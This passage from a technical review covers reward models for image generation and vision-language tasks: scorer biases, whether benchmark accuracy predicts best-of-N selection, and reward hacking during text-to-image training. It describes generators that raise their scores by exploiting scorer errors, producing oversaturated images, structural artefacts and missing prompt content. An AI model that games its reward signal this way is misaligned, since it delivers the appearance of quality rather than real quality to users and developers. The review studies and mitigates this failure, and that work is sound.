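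The percentages are a poor guide to which scorer is most biased, because ReNO multiplies each scorer's output by a different weight (5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP) and the scorers' scales also differ. A scorer that has more influence on the noise will change more pictures even if its preference is no stronger.

The classification of race and gender is another weak point. The team used portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged CLIP's representations for each of eight groups (four racial categories by two genders). They then assigned each generated picture to the group with the nearest average. This measures resemblance to a group of portraits, since generated people have no real identity to check against. The categories also leave out many people.

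Lighting could affect the labels too. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected skin tone as a measure because it varied so much with lighting and shading, but CLIP's representations may partly depend on skin tone. Since HPSv2 seems to favour bright pictures, some of its 89.2% could come from lighter exposure. Human raters could check a sample of the pictures. A developer could also brighten the original pictures, without optimizing them, and count how many labels change.

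The experiments cover only this kind of noise optimization. Best-of-N selection and training optimize the same scores, so they could produce similar shifts, but the sizes may be quite different.

### Removing a bias without exposing another

One way to reduce a bias is to balance the training pairs so that an irrelevant feature no longer predicts which response people preferred. *DT2IT-MRM* does this for writing style, which can reveal which model wrote a response. For each prompt, it picks one model at random to write all the candidate responses.

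This removes much of the difference in style but not all of it, since one model's good answers may still be longer than its bad ones. When all the candidates are poor, a proprietary model writes a better answer, so the source is again a clue to which answer is better. *DT2IT-MRM* varies the proprietary model to limit this. When all the candidates are good, the original model answers again from a degraded image, which produces a worse answer in the same style.

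Training on 50,000 pairs from this data gave 78.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, against 75.7% for the same number of pairs from *MM-RLHF*. The prompts and the labelling method also differed, so the gain can't be attributed to balanced style. The ablations in *DT2IT-MRM* measure benchmark accuracy, not how much style bias remains.

For features that shouldn't matter, a developer could train on matched pairs, entering each pair twice with opposite labels. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by 1, so training pulls the scores together. This would suit two equally good pictures of doctors who differ only in race, but not if the prompt asks for a Black doctor, because the scores should then differ.

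Averaging several scorers is another partial fix, but it works only if their biases differ. Yuan and colleagues' ensemble of nine scorers falls between HPSv2 and PickScore on all three features. With BrushNet, it is about three quarters of the way or more from PickScore to HPSv2. Several of the nine scorers may share HPSv2's biases, and averaging can't remove a bias that most of them have.

Balancing one feature can also make another more useful as a shortcut. Suppose that in 1,000 training pairs, people preferred the longer response 700 times and the shorter one 300 times. The preferred response is also the more confident one in 40% of the first group and 70% of the second. Overall, people preferred the more confident response in 490 of the 1,000 pairs, so confidence is useless as a cue on its own. The developer then balances length by dropping 400 of the 700 pairs at random. Length no longer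 predicts which response people preferred, but confidence now does, because the more confident response is the preferred one in about 330 of the remaining 600 pairs, or 55%.

A reward model trained on the balanced pairs might learn to give confident wording higher scores, though it's unclear how often this happens. To catch it, a developer would need to score matched pairs for several features, including ones the repair didn't target, before and after retraining.

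## Does benchmark accuracy predict better choices among candidates?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs and then use it for best-of-N selection. Several experiments have found that judges with higher benchmark accuracy also choose better responses. In October 2026, however, Li, Fan and colleagues reported that benchmark accuracy didn't predict which of their own scorers would choose best. A developer can check how well a reward model chooses among a particular policy's responses by running a best-of-N test, which measures the quality of the responses the model selects.

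### How to run a best-of-N test

The developer runs best-of-N selection on a set of prompts, sampling responses from the policy that the reward model is meant for, with that policy's real sampling settings. Ties in score are broken at random. The developer then grades each selected response with an independent measure, such as a known answer or a human rating.

The average grade means little without controls. Random choice shows how good the candidates are without selection. Majority vote picks the most common answer, so it needs short answers but no reward model. The developer finds the upper limit by grading all N candidates and taking the best one.

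Li, Fan and colleagues ran this test with 16 candidates for each of 500 difficult questions about photographs. The candidates came from two versions of the same vision-language model, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The scorers are linear heads trained to prefer real captions to altered ones. The log-likelihood judge has no preference training and picks the response to which a vision-language model assigns the highest probability.

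| How the answer was chosen | Correct, 2B policy | Correct, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Shortest response | 58.0% | 44.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Log-likelihood judge | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B scorer | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B scorer | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Best available | 94.0% | 88.4% |

A useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that a selector achieves:

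(selected − random) / (best available − random)

For the 8B policy, this is 54% for the 2B scorer and 8% for majority vote. The vote does badly because the policy's candidates often agree on a wrong answer. On MathVista and MMMU, two established sets of visual questions, agreement is a better sign of correctness, and the vote beat the scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A developer who compared the scorer only with random choice could adopt a reward model that does worse than majority vote.

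Always choosing the best available candidate gives a generous upper limit, because it includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. The 500 questions may also be unusual, since the larger policy did worse on them than the smaller one. Claude wrote the questions, and models from a single family checked them.

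*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a similar test on questions about videos, but leaves out questions whose candidates were all right or all wrong. No selector can change the result on those questions. Leaving them out makes the differences between selectors easier to see, but also larger than they would be on the full set. If half the questions remain, a 4-point gain on them is only a 2-point gain overall. Even on the remaining questions, the paper's two reward models had only a modest lead over majority vote at N = 8.

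The grader also has to be independent of the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in training and testing will be correlated. For example, if the reward model and the grader both overrate long answers, the selected answers will get high grades partly for their length.

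### Equal pairwise accuracy, different choices

With two candidates, a reward model's pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses determines how often it selects a right answer. With more candidates, the kind of error matters too. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a formula for a scorer that simply accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are right, α the share of wrong responses that the scorer accepts and β the share of right responses that it rejects. It accepts a share q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α of all responses. If it accepts at least one candidate, the chance that its choice is right is

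p(1 − β) / q

Suppose 30% of the policy's responses are correct. A strict scorer accepts 65% of the correct responses and 5% of the wrong ones, while a lenient scorer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 80% if ties count as half. With two candidates, both select a correct response 42.6% of the time.

With 16 candidates, the strict scorer selects a right answer 84% of the time and the lenient one only 54%. Out of 100 responses, the strict scorer accepts an average of 19.5 right ones and 3.5 wrong ones, while the lenient one accepts 28.5 right and 24.5 wrong. When there are many candidates, rejecting a good response does little harm because another is usually available, but accepting bad ones makes a wrong selection much more likely.

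The formula assumes that every prompt is equally difficult and that the scorer's errors are independent. In practice, several candidates for one prompt may share the same mistake, and if the scorer gives high scores to responses with that mistake, generating more candidates won't help.

### Correlations between benchmarks and selection

For VL-RewardBench, Li, Wei and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models to generate eight candidates for each question in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and had six judges select among them. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the improvement from selection at 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other. Selection by GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised one model's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

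The benchmark and the selection test overlap, because some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro questions. A judge that can solve these questions will tend to do well on both. The result is therefore good evidence about selection on similar questions but weaker evidence about other tasks such as captioning.

Hu and colleagues ran a broader test for MMRB2, with a separate benchmark for each of its four tasks. They generated eight candidates per prompt from two models, one strong and one weaker, and seven judges chose among them in knockout tournaments. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on a text-to-image benchmark, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark rose from 32% to 45%.

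The correlation between MMRB2 accuracy and selection results was above 0.8 for every task and model. To avoid inflating this correlation, Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges, because these models often serve as graders in such benchmarks. For interleaved generation, they also removed the MMRB2 pairs that came from the benchmark used in the selection test.

But seven judges are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual method transforms the correlation r into

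z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n judges. For r = 0.8 and n = 7, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 2.08. Converting back gives an interval for r of roughly 0.12 to 0.97. Six judges and a correlation of 0.946 give 0.58 to 0.99. Finding high correlations in all eight combinations of task and model makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same seven judges produced all eight, so these aren't independent confirmations.

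A text-only experiment in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate. In it, 113 reward models selected among 16 responses from one language model on seven sets of tasks. Average benchmark score and average selection score correlated at 0.87, which gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91. That interval is probably too narrow, because the 113 include groups of related models that the team trained. The benchmark's mathematics section predicted selection on mathematics and coding tasks especially well, so a developer should look at the section closest to the intended use as well as the overall score.

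### Accurate scorers that choose badly

A reward model can be perfectly accurate on one set of pairs and still make a policy's answers worse. Li, Wen and colleagues took the reward models that they had trained on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, and had each select among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o graded the selected answers on three benchmarks, where higher is better:

| Training data | Accuracy, same dataset | Accuracy, other two datasets | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
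|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 79.3% | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 53.9% | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 71.3% | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

The POVID model had perfect accuracy on POVID but lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points. Accuracy on the other datasets was a better guide, but not a reliable one. The VLFeedback model was the most accurate on them and gave the best results on all three benchmarks, but the RLHF-V model was more accurate than the POVID model on unfamiliar data and did much worse on MM-Vet. The VLFeedback model may also have had an advantage because its preference labels came from GPT-4V, which is closely related to the grader, GPT-4o.

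The results from Li, Fan and colleagues fit less well with the idea that a more accurate scorer chooses better. On VL-RewardBench, their 8B scorer was slightly more accurate than their 2B scorer (68.2% against 66.9%), and the log-likelihood judge was far behind at 56.9%. In the test on 500 questions, the 8B scorer chose better than the 2B scorer for the smaller policy but worse for the larger one. For the larger policy, the log-likelihood judge came within 1.6 points of the 2B scorer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

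They also trained two scorers on different parts of the same set of altered captions, chosen by how much the alteration changed CLIP's score for how well the caption matched its image. They trained one on the quarter of pairs with the largest drop in score, and the other on a quarter in which the score barely changed.

| Test | Edits CLIP missed | Edits CLIP detected |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
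| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The first row leaves out short visual questions and the safety category, where length distorts these scorers' results. The two scorers differ by only 0.6 points on the remaining categories but by 6.4 points on hallucination. The hallucination gap is about 48 of 749 pairs, too many to explain by chance in which pairs were chosen. The reasoning gap is about 21 of 317 pairs and is less certain. Each scorer comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could also come from variation between runs.

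The 6.4-point difference is between two benchmark results, so by itself it doesn't show that benchmarks fail to predict selection. The evidence about selection comes from a separate comparison with the 8B scorer. The scorer trained on edits that CLIP detected did 3.8 points better on a measure of hallucination when choosing captions, but 2.9 points worse when choosing answers to questions, so a single accuracy figure can't rank the two scorers for both tasks.

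It is less clear what the scorers learned differently. CLIP truncates captions to their first 77 tokens, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after that cutoff, and the "missed" quarter was drawn from those pairs. The experiment may therefore compare early edits with late ones as much as obvious edits with subtle ones.

### Training on the policy's own errors

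Li, Fan and colleagues then retrained the 2B scorer on the policies' own responses. For each prompt, they paired a candidate that passed an automatic check with one that failed, which gave 3,462 pairs. Of these, 70% were answers to questions, which they checked against known answers. The rest were captions, which they checked with CHAIR.

CHAIR compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects labelled in the image. If the labels include a dog and a bench, and the caption mentions a dog, a bench and a cat, the cat counts as a hallucination. The version of CHAIR that they report for selection is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, so lower is better. These are averages over two sets of caption prompts and two policies:

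| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.1% |
| The policy's single greedy caption | 37.1% |
| 8B scorer trained on altered captions | 39.7% |
| Retrained 2B scorer | 32.0% |
| Best available | about 8% |

Greedy generation takes the most probable next token at every step, so it produces one caption without selecting among candidates. Compared with that caption, the retrained scorer cut hallucination by 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The 8B scorer did no better than random choice, and even the retrained scorer achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over it.

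The 5.1-point figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the training pairs came from the same candidate pools as the test. A version trained without any pairs from the second set of caption prompts gives a fairer result. It cut hallucination on that set by 4.1 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.9.

Both versions share a more serious limitation, which Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge. CHAIR both supplied the training labels for captions and graded the result, so the scorer may have learned to do well on CHAIR without choosing more accurate captions overall. CHAIR checks only for a fixed list of object types, so a caption gets a perfect score even if it gives the dog the wrong colour, puts it on the wrong side of the bench, or says only "a dog". The experiment shows that the scorer selects captions that mention fewer absent objects, but showing that these captions are better would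 require human ratings of accuracy and detail.

The scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. On the benchmark's hallucination pairs it fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though the scorer had become better at choosing captions from the policy that avoided hallucinated objects.

According to the paper's abstract, the retrained scorer does worse on every reward benchmark. However, its accuracy on MMRB2's reasoning task was effectively unchanged, going from 53.3% to about 54%. In a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter scorer, further training on the policy's errors raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%. Training on a policy's errors therefore doesn't have to reduce benchmark accuracy.

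Another test helps explain why training on altered captions wasn't enough. Li, Fan and colleagues added captions with a planted error to the policy's candidates. The scorers ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time, but the captions they selected had just as many hallucinations as before. Evidently, the scorers could detect a planted error but couldn't identify the most accurate of 16 unaltered captions.

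The result was similar for generated images. Li, Fan and colleagues took 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts and used an object detector to check whether each image had the right objects, counts, colours and positions. A randomly chosen image passed 76.5% of the time, and the best available image passed 95.6% of the time. Choosing with an 8B scorer trained on pairs labelled by the detector raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over random choice (interval 0.5 to 10.3). CLIP, without that training, raised it by 3.0 points, so the benefit of the extra training is uncertain. The same detector labelled the training pairs and graded the chosen images, just as CHAIR did for captions.

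### Why the findings differ

The strong correlations come from judges of very different ability. In VL-RewardBench's main results, the judges' overall accuracy ranges from 28% to 67%, and a judge near the top will probably choose better than one near the bottom. The scorers that Li, Fan and colleagues compare are mostly within a few points of each other, so differences in what they learned can easily outweigh the difference in accuracy.

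Accuracy and selection quality can correlate more weakly among judges with similar accuracies, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 among judges whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points and the same scatter around the trend, it would be only about 0.38. A benchmark can therefore help a developer a lot in choosing between judges with 55% and 75% accuracy, but very little in choosing between judges with 72% and 74%.

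The range of accuracy doesn't explain everything, because the log-likelihood judge scored about ten points below the 2B scorer on VL-RewardBench yet nearly matched it at choosing among candidates. The source of the responses also matters, since most benchmark pairs contain other models' responses, often with errors that a particular policy rarely makes. For the same reason, Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on such pairs can be misleading for training.

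For training, the link with accuracy appears to be weaker still. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 text reward models. Reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts produced about equally good policies, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models with a different base model or different training prompts gave much worse results, even when their benchmark scores were high. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also on text, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Training is also affected by the spread of the reward model's scores and the policy's tendency to exploit the reward model's errors.

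A sensible way to pick a reward model for choosing among candidates is to rule out the weak ones with benchmarks, then run a best-of-N test on the remaining few with the intended policy. The test needs many prompts. If two reward models' choices get different grades on 20% of 500 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±4 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, it is about ±2 points.

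## Why can scores rise while outputs get worse?

Keeping the highest-scoring candidate favours good candidates, but also those that the reward model overrates. Training has the same effect at every step, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 could mean a quality of 3 and no error, or a quality of 0 and an error of 3. On average the two contribute equally, so the expected quality is only 1.5. In general,

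expected quality = score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality at a score of 3 would be 0.6.

This shrinks the gain from optimization but doesn't reverse it. In the first case, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates averages 2.5 in score and 1.25 in quality, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 averages 4.6 and 2.3. The average score is twice the average quality, but searching more candidates still finds better ones.

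### How optimization can reduce quality

One way to lose the gain is through heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. Suppose the reward model scores almost every candidate perfectly but gives a 10 to one in 1,000, whatever its quality. With more candidates, the highest score increasingly belongs to one of these flukes:

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
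|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Quality peaks and then falls back to 0, the average for a randomly chosen candidate. It can't fall lower, because these errors are unrelated to quality.

Quality can fall below that starting point if whatever inflates the score also makes the output worse. Suppose extra saturation adds 1 point to an image's score but takes 2 points off its quality, and saturation varies as much as everything else that affects the score. An image that scores 3 then has an expected quality of −1.5. This scorer would rank only about 40% of ordinary pairs correctly, so a simple accuracy test would reveal the problem.

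The third cause is harder to catch because it appears only once the outputs no longer resemble the training data. Suppose an image with vividness v has a quality of v − v²/4, which rises until v is 2 and then falls. If all the training images have a vividness between 0 and 2, the more vivid image in any pair is the better one, so a scorer that gives one point per unit of vividness will rank every training pair correctly. But it will also give 6 points to an image with a vividness of 6, which has a quality of −3, while no training image scores above 2 or has a quality below 0.

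*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains why some methods are more likely than others to produce high-scoring images that don't match the prompt. Best-of-N selection can only pick from what the generator already produces, but adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise the score can steer it to images it would almost never produce by chance. In one example, the prompt asked for a fly, and this method produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly. When the reward was for darkness, it produced a nearly black image without the white cat in the prompt.

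### Plotting score and quality together

A useful plot shows both the reward score and an independent measure of quality against optimization strength. Strength can be measured by the number of candidate responses, the number of training steps or the distance from the original model. If the score keeps rising after quality has peaked, a higher score no longer reliably indicates a better response beyond that point.

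The best-known version of this plot comes from text, in the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a language model harder against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Using the large model made quality easy to measure at every point, although it is only a substitute for human judges.

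Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, found the same shape with a consistency model, a type of image generator that needs only a few steps. They trained it to maximize a reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a lower β allows stronger optimization. At a high β, the reward model's predictions nearly matched human preference. As β fell, both rose, but the predictions rose faster. Human preference peaked at a β of 0.0001, then declined while the predicted preference kept rising and the outputs became noisy. Shekhar and Zhang don't explain how they measured human preference for this plot, so the shape is more useful than the exact position of the peak.

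Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked two scorers of human preference, HPS and HP. These are the changes from the original model:

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score rose by less than a point while the HP score fell by more than three. Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half of the CLIP gain with hardly any drop in the HPS and HP scores. But HPS and HP are reward models too, so only human comparisons could confirm that the images got worse.

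### Reward hacking in text-to-image training

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward by training Janus-Pro, an image generator with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps. One reward was the preference scorer HPSv2. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third, ORM, was a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained the generator on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

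Training mostly raised scores on the metrics most similar to the reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, aesthetic scores rose but prompt-matching scores fell, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, prompt matching improved and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

The images changed in line with these scores. Optimising for HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while optimising for the other two produced plain pictures centred on the requested objects. With every reward, Hong and colleagues also found structural artefacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

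To find out whether scorers penalize such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with artefacts:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Artefact image higher | Accuracy, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
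| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 is indistinguishable from guessing, and Aesthetic Score is worse, so training on it could encourage artefacts. Grounding DINO and ORM are right in about three quarters of the pairs they separate, but they score most pairs as ties, which do not discourage the artefact during training.

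Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as the remedy. It asks a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They left the model unchanged and used about 200 labelled images to refine the question, with an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote it based on the model's mistakes. The 80% is a fair estimate only if those images don't overlap with the 202 test pairs.

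They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. These are overall scores on WISE, a test in which GPT-4o grades images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
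| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Training the small model on any of the rewards raised its overall score, and HPSv2 raised all three grades. So GPT-4o graded the trained model higher than the original despite the artefacts. The clearest case of harm is the larger model trained on HPSv2. Its aesthetic grade rose by 10 points out of 100, but realism fell by 7 and consistency by 2. The overall score fell because WISE gives consistency 70% of the weight. With equal weights, it would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. So whether this training made the model worse depends on what its users need.

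ArtifactReward helped in every row, mostly by improving realism. With HPSv2 on the larger model, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, while the aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582. However, only AI judges graded the trained models. Humans need to check these results, because GPT-4o was right on only about 60% of text-to-image pairs in MMRB2.

### Losing parts of the prompt

In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on the reward model HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the score stayed high. Kao and colleagues suggest that HPSv3 favours attractive pictures of people. One example can't establish that, but a developer could test it by adding people to other pictures and comparing the scores.

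This training lowered the generator's score on UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following, by 2.2 points for short prompts, but raised its score on TIIF, a similar test, by 3.5 points.

A much larger preference dataset doesn't remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes and used it to train the generator FLUX.2-dev. The reward model's score kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, even the best of five checkpoints beat the original model in only 50.7% of comparisons. On faithfulness to the prompt, the trained model lost more often than it won, and the gap widened with further training.

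Ban and colleagues argue that a single preference score lets gains in appearance make up for missing content. Their votes compare images from many generators, so a model trained on them can learn what makes an image attractive more easily than it can learn to penalize a missing object, which decides the vote less often.

### Combining rewards

Averaging two scorers reduces error if they make different mistakes. In the first example, a response that one scorer rated 3 had an expected quality of 1.5. If two equally good scorers with independent errors give an average of 3, the expected quality is 2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only about 1.6, close to the 1.5 from one scorer.

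HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score seem to share some errors, perhaps because both use CLIP. When Shekhar and Zhang trained on HPSv2 without a drift penalty, the model scored 6.54 on Aesthetic Score, higher than any version trained with a penalty (6.31 to 6.39), but only 0.30 on ImageReward, where the other versions scored 0.50 to 0.65. A developer who used only Aesthetic Score as the independent check would have picked the version trained without a penalty.

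Combining different kinds of reward looks more promising. Hong and colleagues' larger model reached 0.516 on WISE with HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, well above its score with either reward alone. But the images were still oversaturated, and the artefacts remained because neither reward reliably penalizes them. Yuan and colleagues found that their simple ensemble of nine scorers could also lead to reward hacking in inpainting.

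### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with written criteria. Kao and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether an image meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of "yes". Another model writes the first criteria from 256 preference pairs. Kao and colleagues then fit the weights to the human choices with logistic regression, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful criteria to zero. They use the pairs that the rubric still gets wrong to write new criteria.

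They compared this method with HPSv3 and with AutoRule, an earlier way to generate rubrics:

| Training reward | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 62.7 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |

Both rubric methods avoided the losses on UniGenBench++. They also used a newer vision-language model than HPSv3 did, so some of the gain may come from the model instead of the rubrics. AutoRule accounts for most of the improvement over HPSv3 in three of the four columns, so the way of learning the criteria probably matters less there.

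Thirty human annotators chose among four images for each of 20 prompts, and picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The published interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is about what 600 independent choices would give, but the real uncertainty is larger because there were only 20 prompts.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing. Ban and colleagues split each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and used the share answered "yes" as the reward. Training on this reward alone produced washed-out images that beat the original model's only 36.6% of the time. When combined with a preference reward, it encouraged the model to add objects that made the requested ones easier to recognize. For a prompt that asked for toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model added a solid wooden horse.

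They therefore added a second checklist that penalizes unrequested additions. Applying it to every prompt also removed harmless scenery, so they restricted it to prompts that require strict adherence, such as one for a logo with no background but not "cat in red moccasins". With their own preference model, this restriction raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%.

### Detectors for known failures

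Ban and colleagues trained a model with these rewards, then looked through 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The model added garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each problem.

The text detector needs only the new image. The style detector also needs the original model's image for the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from one picture how much realism is too much. It compares the two images in both orders and picks the more photorealistic one each time. This check applies only to prompts that request a non-photographic style.

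The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. Suppose an image's standardized preference reward is +1.8. If a detector finds garbled text, the reward becomes 0. A reward that is already negative stays as it is, and a clean image gets no bonus. The alternative is to add a separate reward for passing the detectors, which gives the policy another score to exploit. These are win rates against the original model, with intervals of about 2.5 points either way:

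| Training reward | Ban and colleagues' preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and prompt checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Also penalizing additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Also using detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Also using detectors, as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the third and fourth models' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

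The veto clearly beat the added reward, although the team tried only one weight for the added reward, and a smaller one might have done less damage. But the veto didn't improve on the model trained without detectors, possibly because it reduced the two problems but made outputs worse in other ways. The best result came from averaging the weights of the models trained with and without detectors, which tended to fail on different prompts.

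Gemini used the same 1,000 prompts behind these figures to choose the best checkpoint of each run, and each result comes from a single training run. The strongest evidence is a blind test in which users of a public leaderboard compared images from many models. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202, with uncertainties of 14 and 13 points. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without detectors or weight averaging reached 1190, so most of the gain came from combining preference and checklist rewards.

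### Limits on drift

Developers can use a drift penalty without knowing in advance how the reward model will fail. The penalty keeps outputs close to those of the original model, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable. Shekhar and Zhang tested penalties based on four measures of drift, training with each of four scorers. For every scorer, all four penalties gave better ImageReward scores than training without a penalty.

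A penalty's effect depends on what it measures. Earlier work on noise optimization limited how far the starting noise could move, but Zhai and colleagues point out that a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. Their method instead penalizes a measure of change in the resulting images. When both methods optimized the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred images from Zhai and colleagues' method to those from the earlier one 80.3% of the time. With a newer generator and HPSv2, they preferred them only 55.8% of the time.

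The measure is approximate. It compares the overall size of the generator's denoising signals from the original and adjusted noise, so it can be zero even if the images differ. The distance from the original model's images is better evidence. It is 0.063 for the new method and 0.281 for the old one.

Penalizing drift also blocks useful changes. Zhai and colleagues found that a weak penalty allowed reward hacking and a strong one left little improvement. Ban and colleagues list a small penalty in their training settings, but their preference-only models still dropped requested content, so a small penalty may not be enough.

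### What to monitor during training

The most important check is to have people regularly compare new images from the current and original models, generated from the same prompts, without knowing which model made which. With 400 prompts and one comparison each, a win rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. Asking separately about appearance and faithfulness to the prompt helps, since a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

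Automatic measures can run more often, but they should check something different from what the training reward checks. For a preference reward, an object detector and a text reader are better choices than another preference scorer. Ba and colleagues also measure the share of images that every scorer rates below the original model's. In their system, a vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse, removes the scorer responsible and restores an earlier checkpoint.

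Diversity has to be measured separately, because a policy that draws nearly the same attractive cow every time can still have an excellent average score. Hong and colleagues noticed less varied images after training on Grounding DINO or ORM, but didn't measure how much variety was lost. A developer could generate 10 images for each of 50 fixed prompts and track how similar the images for each prompt are. As the images become more alike, GRPO also becomes more likely to amplify noise in the scores.

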